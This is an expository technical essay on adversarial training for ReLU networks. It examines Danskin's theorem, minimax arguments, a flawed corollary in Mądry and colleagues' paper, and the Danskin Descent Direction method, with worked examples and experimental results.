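# Does Minimax Duality Justify Treating Adversarial Training as Data Augmentation for ReLU Networks?

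## Adversarial training, data augmentation and the two claims that link them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input slightly to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered input with the original, correct label. Researchers often describe this as data augmentation, the older practice of enlarging a training set with modified copies of its examples. Danskin's theorem, which is about differentiating a maximum, and the minimax theorems, which are about games between two opponents, seem to support this description. But networks built from ReLU units, which are very common, break several of the theorems' assumptions.

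### Adversarial examples and the robust loss

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. They used optimisation to find changes that raised the network's error. Random noise does far less damage. Their networks still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise that made them hardly readable to a person, but none of the adversarial versions.

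Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in the form that most later work uses. They first fix a set S of allowed perturbations δ. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than some amount ε. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on the perturbed input x + δ with its correct label y. The robust loss on that input is

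φ(θ) = the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in S,

and the aim of training is to find the θ that makes φ(θ), averaged over the data, as small as possible. This is a min-max problem: the model picks θ, and an adversary then picks the worst δ against that θ. A perturbation that attains the maximum is a maximiser, and there may be several.

Nobody can search all of S for a large network, so practitioners approximate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treats the loss as a linear function of the input near x. If the loss really were linear, the worst perturbation would push every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

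δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss and ∇ₓ its gradient in the input. For logistic regression, where the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum, this single step finds the exact maximiser. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π moves the point back into the allowed region if a step has left it.

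In each round of adversarial training, the training code draws a batch of examples and runs the attack on each one with the weights frozen. It then freezes the perturbed inputs, computes the gradient of the loss in θ at those inputs, and moves the weights a step downhill. It discards the perturbed inputs and repeats the process on the next batch, now attacking a slightly different model. Rivas and Frank (2026), who train income classifiers this way in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, say their code froze the attacked inputs by "detaching" them before the update, so that no derivative flows back through the attack.

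Adversarial training partly protects a network against attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the model. After adversarial training, the same architecture classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked images correctly. Their training used seven attack steps, so each weight update needed eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

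### Three kinds of added data

"Data augmentation" covers practices that differ in how the added data relate to the model.

Static augmentation uses a perturbed dataset that is made once and never changed. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021), which attacks language models by swapping words for synonyms, describes the usual recipe: train a model, attack it on every training example, then train a new model on the original and attacked examples together. The new model never trains on attacks computed against itself. Rivas and Frank built such a dataset by combining the clean data with ten PGD-perturbed copies, all computed against one frozen model that had been trained normally.

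In image classification, the training code usually crops, flips or blanks out part of each picture, with new random choices each time the picture comes up, regardless of what the model currently gets wrong. Since the distribution of these transformations stays the same throughout training, a set made in advance is a finite sample from it, and a big enough sample should work nearly as well as fresh transformations. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports roughly that for PRIME, a scheme of random transformations. On CIFAR-10, four transformed copies per image, made before training, were enough for good robustness to common image corruptions. On larger datasets, generating the transformations during training brought a modest further gain of 1.6%.

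Regenerated attacks are the perturbations from the training loop above, recomputed against the current model. Every weight update changes the distribution that the next batch comes from, so there is no single distribution to sample, and the sampling argument for making the set in advance no longer applies.

The field's terminology does little to distinguish adversarial training from data augmentation. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies extra data collected before training, random transformations during training and adversarial attacks all as "data enhancement". The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial training as a method that "augments training data with adversarial examples generated iteratively during training", although the iterative generation fits less easily under the label of augmentation.

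The early papers were more careful. Szegedy and colleagues argued that ordinary image deformations are inefficient because they come from the same distribution throughout training, and proposed an adaptive scheme instead. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training set. A small digit classifier trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on clean test images, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

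A year later Goodfellow and colleagues called the procedure "somewhat different from other data augmentation schemes", because the usual transformations imitate inputs expected at test time, while adversarial inputs rarely occur naturally. They also kept updating the examples against the current model, and they compared adversarial training with training on random noise of the same maximum size. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Networks trained with noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. Perturbations chosen without using the model are therefore a poor substitute for adversarial ones. The comparison did not test whether a well-chosen fixed set of adversarial examples could replace the updated ones.

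Mądry and colleagues provided the mathematical backing for treating adversarial training as data augmentation. They described the update as replacing each input with its adversarial version and "normally training the network on the perturbed input", and cited Danskin's theorem to explain why this should lower the robust loss.

### The step claim and the dataset claim

Two different claims can hide behind the word "augmentation".

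The *step claim* is that each update may treat the perturbed input as fixed data. This needs an argument because the maximiser depends on θ, so the slope of φ might contain an extra term for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign function in FGSM has a derivative that is zero or undefined everywhere, so the gradient does not account for how the adversary will react. They also tried differentiable attacks, which do include this reaction in the gradient, and found a weaker regularising effect. Danskin's theorem offers a better defence, since under its conditions the extra term vanishes at a true maximum. How often those conditions hold is in dispute. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, argue that treating the perturbed input as fixed makes sense only where the maximiser is unique, which they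 consider too strong an assumption for most real situations.

The *dataset claim* is that ordinary training on some perturbed dataset, made once and never changed, would give the same robust model as adversarial training. This claim is much stronger than the other, and if true it would be very useful, because one could run the attack once instead of at every update. Its support comes from minimax theorems, which give conditions under which the adversary loses nothing by moving first. Because the claim is only that such a dataset exists, it is not refuted by a static set that performs badly, such as one made by attacking an ordinary model.

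A one-parameter example shows that the step claim can hold while the dataset claim fails. Let the model be a single number θ and the perturbation a single number δ, both between −1 and 1, with loss

g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − θ².

For positive θ the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and for negative θ it is δ = −1, so the robust loss is φ(θ) = 2|θ| − θ². Its minimum is 0, at θ = 0, and its maximum is 1, at θ = ±1. At θ = 0.5 the maximiser is δ = 1, and with δ held fixed, the gradient of g in θ is 2δ − 2θ = 1. The slope of φ there is 2 − 2θ, which is also 1. The gradient and the slope agree at every θ except 0, where every perturbation gives the same loss and φ has a corner. Adversarial training with small steps therefore moves θ toward 0 and keeps it nearby, because δ changes sign whenever θ crosses zero and the next update pushes θ back.

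Suppose instead that δ stays fixed at 1. The first update from θ = 0.5 is identical, but δ no longer changes sign when θ crosses zero. The loss 2θ − θ² therefore keeps falling until θ = −1, where the robust loss is at its highest. For any fixed δ, the loss 2θδ − θ² is concave in θ, so its minimum is at one end of θ's range. Mixing many perturbations into one dataset does not help, because the average loss depends only on the average δ. No fixed data could therefore have produced the result of the successful run, even though every update in that run treated the perturbed input as fixed data.

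### Kinks, convexity and concavity

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. A point where a unit switches on or off is called a kink. A ReLU network combines these units with weighted sums. Both operations are continuous and piecewise linear, so every ReLU network is a continuous, piecewise linear function of its input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives the converse, that every such function can be written as a ReLU network.

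ReLU networks are continuous, although some wording in the literature suggests otherwise. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in their abstract that deep networks learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". They had found that a tiny change in input can cause a large change in output, but a continuous function can be steep enough to do this. When Mądry and colleagues explain why a ReLU network falls outside Danskin's theorem, they refer to "the set of discontinuities", meaning discontinuities in the gradient. The step claim needs a perturbation that maximises the loss. A continuous loss always attains its maximum on a closed and bounded set of perturbations, but a discontinuous one might not.

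Discussions of this topic tend to conflate three properties, and the kinks concern only the first. *Smoothness in the weights* means that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists everywhere and is continuous. *Convexity in the weights* means that the loss midway between two settings of the weights never exceeds the average of the losses at those settings. *Concavity in the perturbation*, the adversary's variable, means that the loss at a perturbation midway between two others is never less than the average of the losses at those two.

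The step claim rests on Danskin's theorem, which assumes smoothness, plus a unique maximiser if the update is to be the exact gradient of φ, but does not assume convexity or concavity. The dataset claim rests on a minimax argument that assumes convexity and concavity rather than smoothness. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so either claim may still hold without them, but it would need a different justification.

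Logistic regression's loss is smooth and convex in the weights, but it is also convex in the perturbation, so concavity in the perturbation fails even for one of the simplest classifiers. Letting the dataset hold several perturbed copies of each input in chosen proportions restores concavity, because the average loss is linear, and therefore concave, in those proportions. No similar change to the dataset fixes a loss that isn't convex in the weights. The one-parameter example above is smooth everywhere and linear in δ, but the dataset claim still fails for it, solely because the term −θ² makes the loss non-convex in θ.

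A ReLU network with a hidden layer has none of the three properties. Its kinks rule out smoothness. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found many separate local maxima around each image, with the loss dipping along the line between any two of them, which rules out concavity. The loss is also not convex in the weights, even for a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = v · ReLU(wx). For the input x = 1 and a label for which a higher output means a higher loss, the weights (v, w) = (4, 0) and (0, 4) both give an output of 0, while their midpoint (2, 2) gives 4 and therefore a higher loss.

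Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), is a smooth curve with nearly the same shape as the ReLU, and using it instead removes every kink. In the example, the outputs become about 2.8 and 0 at the ends and 4.3 in the middle, so the midpoint is still the worst of the three. Smoothing the network therefore meets a condition that the step claim was missing, but it doesn't help the dataset claim.

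## When the gradient can be taken at a fixed maximiser

The step claim holds if the gradient of the loss in θ, with the perturbation held fixed at a maximiser, is also the gradient of the robust loss φ. A theorem John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which the two gradients are equal.

### Danskin's theorem

The set S of allowed perturbations must be compact, which for images means closed and bounded. The usual limit of ε per pixel ensures this. For each δ, the loss g(θ, δ) must have a gradient in θ, and that gradient must be jointly continuous in θ and δ, so that small changes in both change it only slightly. The loss must also be continuous, as Cevher (2023) specifies in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Mądry and colleagues omit this condition from their statement, but without it a maximiser might not exist.

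The theorem concerns the directional derivative φ′(θ; h), the rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move in direction h. Write S*(θ) for the set of maximisers at θ. Then

φ′(θ; h) = the maximum of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over all δ in S*(θ).

If there is only one maximiser δ*, the right-hand side is simply h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*) for every direction h, and φ has an ordinary gradient:

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

This is why training code may compute the update without differentiating through the attack, as Rivas and Frank do by detaching the attacked inputs.

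Papers often quote the theorem without the condition that the maximiser is unique. For example, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write that the gradient of a maximisation problem equals the gradient of the objective at the optimum. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, φ may have a corner, where it has no gradient. But Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, shows that wherever φ does have a gradient, it equals the objective's gradient at any maximiser. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) gives an example from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. In its problem, several transport plans can be equally good, but all of them produce the same gradient.

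### Why the maximiser's movement drops out

Danskin's formula has no term for the maximiser's movement. Suppose the maximiser δ*(θ) is unique and changes smoothly with θ. The robust loss is then φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*(θ)), and by the chain rule its gradient is the gradient of g at a fixed maximiser plus the effect on g of moving δ* with its first argument, θ, held fixed.

The second term is zero because δ*(θ) is the worst perturbation for the model at θ. If we attack that model with the perturbation meant for a nearby model θ′, the loss g(θ, δ*(θ′)) cannot exceed g(θ, δ*(θ)). With θ fixed, the loss as a function of θ′ therefore peaks at θ′ = θ, and a smooth function has zero slope at a peak. Economists call results of this kind envelope theorems, and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists Danskin's theorem among them.

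For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. For θ in the same range, the maximiser is δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2. When θ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, φ rises by 0.055. With δ fixed at 0.5, g rises by 0.050, so the maximiser's movement accounts for the remaining 0.005. When θ rises only to 0.51, φ rises by 0.00505, and the movement accounts for 0.00005 of that. A step one tenth as long makes the movement's contribution one hundredth as large, so the movement contributes nothing to the derivative of φ.

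### The proof

The chain-rule argument relies on the maximiser moving smoothly, which it often does not. Yu's proof avoids differentiating the maximiser by bounding the slope of φ from above and below.

For the lower bound, pick any maximiser δ* at θ and take a step of length t in direction h. At the new weights, φ is at least as large as the loss at δ*, because φ is the maximum over all perturbations. At the old weights the two are equal. Therefore

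[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ*) − g(θ, δ*)] / t.

As t shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). The slope of φ is therefore at least this value for every maximiser δ*, so it is at least the maximum in Danskin's formula.

For the upper bound, let δₜ be a maximiser at the new weights θ + th. Now the loss at δₜ equals φ at the new weights and is at most φ at the old ones, so the inequality reverses:

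[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≤ [g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ)] / t.

By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side equals h · ∇_θ g at δₜ and some weights between θ and θ + th. Let t shrink to zero through a sequence of values. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the perturbations δₜ converges to a perturbation δ̄ in S. Along this subsequence, the gradients converge to ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) by joint continuity. Each δₜ maximises g at θ + th, so by continuity δ̄ maximises g at θ. The slope of φ is therefore at most the maximum in Danskin's formula, which is also the lower bound, so the two are equal.

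Only the upper bound uses compactness and joint continuity, and only along sequences of maximisers. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* therefore states the theorem with conditions on those sequences alone. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) gives another variant, which avoids the compactness argument by replacing exact maximisers with approximate ones.

### What the theorem does not assume

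The proof does not require g to be concave in the perturbation δ or convex in the weights, and it never takes a derivative in δ. Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima around each image. These make the worst perturbation hard to find, but they do not affect the theorem, which concerns only the gradient once that perturbation has been found.

S need not be convex either. Maini and colleagues train image classifiers against perturbations that meet at least one of three limits: on the largest change to any pixel, on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or on the sum of the absolute changes. The midpoint of two allowed perturbations may break all three limits, but the combined set is still compact, so it satisfies the theorem's condition. A finite list of perturbations, such as the synonym swaps in attacks on language models, is compact too. For a finite list, Yu shows that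 directional derivatives of g in θ are enough, without any continuity condition on the gradient.

The maximiser may also jump as θ changes. Take g(θ, δ) = θδ, again with δ between −1 and 1. The maximiser is −1 for negative θ and 1 for positive θ, while φ(θ) = |θ| changes continuously. Yu includes a result by the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal that covers such cases. If g is differentiable in θ and its slopes satisfy a mild bound, the total change in φ along a line is the integral of the slopes at fixed maximisers, whichever maximiser one picks at a tie. In the example, the slope is −1 between θ = −1 and θ = 0, and 1 between θ = 0 and θ = 1. The integral is therefore 0, which matches φ being 1 at both ends.

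### Losses that are convex in the weights

Convexity in the weights is optional, but it allows a stronger conclusion. When g is convex in θ for every δ, φ is convex as well, and the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, even when there are ties. A subgradient at θ is a vector v such that the straight-line prediction φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) never exceeds φ(θ′), for any other weights θ′. The proof takes one line. With v = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*),

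φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ*) ≥ g(θ, δ*) + v · (θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ).

The first inequality holds because φ is a maximum, the second because g is convex in θ, and the equality because δ* is a maximiser at θ. Under the theorem's continuity conditions, the subgradients are exactly the gradients at the maximisers and their weighted averages.

A subgradient is useful even where φ has no gradient. If θ° minimises φ, putting θ′ = θ° into the inequality gives v · (θ − θ°) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ°). The right side is positive unless θ is already optimal, so a small enough step along −v brings the weights closer to θ°, although φ may rise on that step.

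*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex version to analyse robust learning of Gaussian distributions. The loss is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the paper first rewrites the problem in other parameters. Neural networks do not generally allow such a rewriting.

The convex version also has a form, due to Dimitri Bertsekas and given by Cevher, in which g need not be differentiable in θ and subgradients of g replace its gradients. This covers a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which has a kink where the margin is 1. Kinks alone therefore don't rule out the step claim, but a ReLU network has them without the convexity that would make them harmless.

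### A linear example

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can compute the exact slope of φ and compare it with the gradient at a fixed maximiser. Let the weights be w = (2, −1), the input x = (1, 1) and the label y = 1, with no bias term. The margin is y(w · x) = 2 − 1 = 1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so a smaller margin means a higher loss. The adversary may move each coordinate of x by up to 0.1.

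The adversary reduces the margin by lowering the coordinate with the positive weight and raising the one with the negative weight. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which changes the input to (0.9, 1.1) and lowers the margin to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The loss rises from about 0.313 to 0.403.

The same reasoning works for any number of coordinates. A perturbation changes the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ, and the adversary can choose each δᵢ separately. The lowest possible value of each term is −ε|wᵢ|, so the worst-case margin is

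y(w · x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where b is the bias. In the example the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, as found above. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this penalty in 2014, although their printed formula gives it the wrong sign when y = −1. Lecture notes from MIT make the same calculation for linear regression and point out that the sum of absolute weights is usually large when there are many inputs, so tiny changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

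The formula turns the robust loss into an ordinary function of w, which we can differentiate directly. At w = (2, −1) its gradient is −0.332 × (1 − 0.1, 1 + 0.1), or about (−0.299, −0.365), where 0.332 is the probability the model gives to the wrong label on the attacked input. Differentiating the logistic loss with the attacked input fixed at (0.9, 1.1) gives exactly the same gradient, −0.332 × (0.9, 1.1).

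The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss. The adversarial penalty instead reduces the margin inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example confidently. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference mattered in deeper networks. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on handwritten digits, but L1 weight decay on the first layer left training error stuck above 5%, even with a coefficient of only 0.0025.

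Suppose someone stores the attacked input (0.9, 1.1) and keeps training on it. The stored copy remains the worst case as long as w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, whatever their sizes. But both components of the gradient are negative, so each update raises both weights. With a step size of 1, the sixth update takes w₂ from −0.03 to 0.06. From then on, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, −0.1), so the stored copy shifts the second coordinate in the wrong direction.

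The error grows with w₂. At w = (2, 0.5), for example, the true worst-case margin is 2.25, but the stored copy gives 2.35. The stored copy also overstates the benefit of increasing w₂, since a one-unit increase adds 1.1 to the margin on the stored copy but only 0.9 to the true worst-case margin. In a linear model, the worst perturbation depends only on the label and the signs of the weights, so when one weight changes sign, the stored copy of every training example stops being the worst case at once. The gradient at the regenerated maximiser remains exact on both sides of the sign change. Different perturbations are equally bad only at w₂ = 0.

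### A penalty that makes the maximiser unique

The jump at w₂ = 0 comes from the hard limit on the perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the limit and charge the adversary for the size of the perturbation instead. With squared Euclidean length as the measure of size, the robust loss becomes

φ_γ(θ) = the maximum of g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² over all δ,

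where a larger γ makes large perturbations more expensive.

The penalty adds downward curvature. Suppose the gradient of g in the input changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. Then g curves upward by at most L in any direction, while the penalty curves downward by γ. If γ is greater than L, the whole expression curves downward by at least γ − L everywhere. This property, called strong concavity, guarantees exactly one maximiser, which gradient ascent can find efficiently. If γ = L, the expression is still concave but may have more than one maximiser.

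Sinha and colleagues also need the loss to be smooth in the weights. They assume that its gradients with respect to the weights and the input are both Lipschitz in the weights and in the input. Under these assumptions φ_γ has an ordinary gradient everywhere, equal to the gradient at the fixed maximiser. The maximiser moves by at most M/(γ − L) times the change in the weights, where M bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights, so a stored copy gradually goes out of date. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (2021) also uses strong concavity to obtain a unique maximiser and a differentiable robust loss.

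In the linear example, the logistic loss curves upward in the input by at most ‖w‖²/4 = 1.25, so γ = 10 is more than large enough. The worst perturbation is then about (−0.06, 0.03), proportional to the weights rather than to their signs. As w₂ rises through zero, the second component passes continuously through zero instead of jumping from 0.1 to −0.1. Larger weights raise the bound of 1.25 and need a larger γ, so guaranteeing that γ is large enough for a whole training run requires a limit on the weights.

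Sinha and colleagues prove that training on φ_γ approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems, apart from a fixed error if the attack finds only an approximate maximiser. The guarantee covers only small perturbations, because γ has to be large. In their main digit experiments, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they lowered γ to allow larger perturbations, it was not strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and they describe their method in that case as a heuristic like the others. The argument also does not apply to a penalty on the largest change to any pixel, the measure most image attacks use, because that penalty does not add curvature in every direction.

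A ReLU network does not satisfy the smoothness conditions. Its gradient in the input jumps by a fixed amount at a kink, so no finite L exists. For example, two ReLU units can produce the loss ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) = |t|. If the clean input is t = 0, the adversary maximises |t| − (γ/2)t², which has two global maximisers, t = 1/γ and t = −1/γ. Raising γ brings them closer together but never merges them. If the clean input is near the kink but not at it, within a distance of 1/γ, one of the two points is better, but the other is still a local maximum where gradient ascent can stop.

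The gradient with respect to the weights also jumps at kinks, so it lacks the joint continuity that Danskin's original theorem requires, and generalised gradients are needed in place of ordinary ones. Sinha and colleagues instead recommend smooth units such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve that joins the straight half without a kink. The softplus log(1 + e^(βt))/β is also smooth and approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its maximum curvature is β/4. A closer approximation to the ReLU may therefore require a larger γ, in which case the guarantee covers only smaller perturbations.

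## Several worst-case inputs at once

An attack returns one perturbation per input, but Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all the perturbations that maximise the loss. This difference doesn't matter when there is only one such perturbation. When several tie for the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at another, which increases the robust loss φ.

Mądry and colleagues believed they had ruled this out, but the result they relied on, Corollary A.2, is false. They derive it from Danskin's theorem in an appendix to their paper. According to the corollary, at any maximiser δ̄ where the gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) is not zero, the negative of that gradient is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. The corollary does not require the maximiser to be unique, so if it were true, it would justify the usual update even at a tie.

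### The error in the proof

Write h for the gradient at δ̄. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, Danskin's formula gives

φ′(θ; h) = the maximum of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over all maximisers δ ≥ h · h = ‖h‖² > 0.

So φ rises when θ moves along h. Mądry and colleagues conclude that φ falls when θ moves along −h.

That would follow if φ had a gradient at θ, because the slope along −h would then be minus the slope along h. But the directional derivative is one-sided, and at a corner φ can rise in both directions. Putting −h into the formula gives

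φ′(θ; −h) = the maximum of −h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over all maximisers δ.

The maximiser δ̄ contributes −‖h‖² to this maximum, so the slope along −h is at least −‖h‖². This is another lower bound, but proving descent requires an upper bound below zero. The step lowers φ only if the gradient at every tied maximiser makes an angle of less than 90° with h.

The slip is easy to miss. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) repeats the corollary and explains that "−d is a descent direction" means the derivative along d is positive, though it adds that its own problem does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

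The argument does work when the inner problem is a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it for an attacker who changes both the input and the model to reduce the same loss. The minimum over inputs is at most the loss at any single input, so lowering the loss at one minimiser lowers the minimum. Lowering a maximum requires lowering the loss at every input tied for it.

### Two counterexamples

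Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. In a lecture, Cevher, a co-author, explains the problem with the loss g(θ, δ) = θδ, whose maximum over δ between −1 and 1 is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is 0 for every δ, so every δ is a worst case. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient in θ is then 1, and the corollary implies that reducing θ will lower φ. But a step with learning rate η moves θ to −η, where φ equals η, so φ rises however small the learning rate is.

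One could dismiss this example, because θ = 0 is already the minimum of φ and every step from there leads up. But the failure also occurs at points where φ could still fall. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and an adversary with two perturbations, which produce the losses

2a + b and −a + b.

The robust loss φ is the larger of the two losses. At a = b = 0 both losses are 0, and their gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of size η against the first gradient moves the weights to (−2η, −η), where the first loss is −5η but the second is η, so φ rises by η. A step of size η against the second gradient moves them to (η, −η), where the first loss is η, so φ again rises by η. A step of η along (0, −1) lowers both losses by η, so a descent direction exists even though neither maximiser alone gives one.

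### Combining the maximisers

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method for finding such directions. It collects several perturbations of the same input and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights at each one. It then looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1. Finally, it rescales this vector to a fixed length and updates the network's weights in the opposite direction.

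In the example with two weights, every weighted average of the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) has 1 as its second component. The shortest is therefore (0, 1), which is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second. The step that lowered both losses moved the weights in the opposite direction to this average.

To see why this works in general, let v be the shortest average and u the gradient at any of the tied maximisers. Then u · v is at least ‖v‖², because otherwise mixing a little of u into v would give a shorter average. Danskin's formula therefore gives a slope along −v of at most −‖v‖², the upper bound the corollary lacked. If v is zero, no direction has a negative slope. That happens in the example with θδ, where the gradients range from −1 to 1 and their averages include 0.

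The guarantee depends on having the gradients at all the maximisers. If the attacks miss one, the loss at that perturbation may still rise. DDi also requires much more computation. With seven-step attacks, collecting ten perturbations would take about 80 gradient computations per update instead of eight.

### Tests of DDi

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10. They report that DDi found better directions than a PGD adversary. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi, and training was more stable. But they claim the early gain only for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the current batch.

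In a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher describes this as the setting that the theory covers. A further experiment added batch normalisation, ReLU units and momentum (which blends earlier gradients into each update), all of which the theory leaves out. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, Latorre and colleagues concede that PGD training still does better and that current theory cannot explain why. This is a serious limitation, since many image classifiers use both. The correction to the mathematics is sound, but the experiments don't show that the mistake had made adversarial training less effective.

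In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried DDi on text classifiers, where it at first seemed to work extremely well. They trained the language model DeBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then attacked it with programs that alter words or characters. Under DeepWordBug, which alters characters, accuracy was 20.1% with ordinary training and 66.7% with DDi.

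The improvement arose because the DDi model's confidence gave the attacks almost no information to guide their search. The attacks try changes and look for those that reduce the model's confidence in its prediction, but the DDi model's average confidence was 99.97% on clean reviews and barely lower on attacked ones. Raina and colleagues then rescaled the model's outputs during the attack to bring its confidence back to a realistic level. This calibration does not change which class the model predicts. When they applied the resulting attacks to the original DDi model, its accuracy fell to 22.9%.

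They traced the overconfidence to the step in DDi that rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Other training methods showed the same apparent gain when they included that step:

| Training method | TextFooler | TextFooler, calibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
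| PGD, rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

The second row involves no adversarial training. The last two rows are the most informative to compare, because both methods rescale the gradient but only DDi combines several perturbations. After calibration, DDi does slightly better under TextFooler, which swaps words, and worse under DeepWordBug. Both differences are within the variation between runs. The trial is an imperfect test of descent directions, because DDi and PGD perturbed the numerical representations of words during training, while the attacks edited the text itself.

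### How common ties are

At randomly chosen weights, it would be a coincidence for worst-case inputs to tie exactly and give different gradients. Under Danskin's conditions, φ has a gradient at almost every θ, and Yu's result means that any maximiser gives the correct gradient wherever one exists.

Training does not pick weights at random, though. It pushes down the highest loss, often until another perturbation becomes equally bad. Logistic regression shows how this can lead to an exact tie. Suppose an input is (1, 0.05) with label 1, and the adversary may move each coordinate by 0.1. The worst-case margin is

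w₁ + 0.05w₂ − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|).

When w₂ is positive, each unit of it adds 0.05 to the clean margin but lets the adversary remove 0.1. When w₂ is negative, it lowers the clean margin and the adversary lowers it further. The best value is therefore w₂ = 0, where the model ignores the second coordinate and every perturbation of it is equally bad. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), which analyses the adversarial logistic loss, has to treat weights that are zero in its reference solution separately, because moving such a weight in either direction increases the amount the adversary can remove from the margin.

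For neural networks, the best-known evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues' random restarts of PGD. For each of several test images, they used 100,000 starting points and ran the attack until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the region, with angles between them close to 90°. In the talk, Cevher shows similar measurements under a heading that describes optimised perturbations as "typically not unique".

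Danskin's theorem gives an exact gradient whenever one perturbation has a higher loss than all the others, even by a small margin. The size of the margin still matters because training takes steps of finite length. In the earlier example with losses 2a + b and −a + b, lowering the second loss by 0.01 makes the first perturbation the only maximiser at a = b = 0. A step of size η against its gradient changes the first loss to −5η and the second to −0.01 + η. The robust loss, initially 0, falls if η is less than 0.01 and rises if η is more. With a smaller gap between the two losses, the step would have to be shorter to reduce the robust loss.

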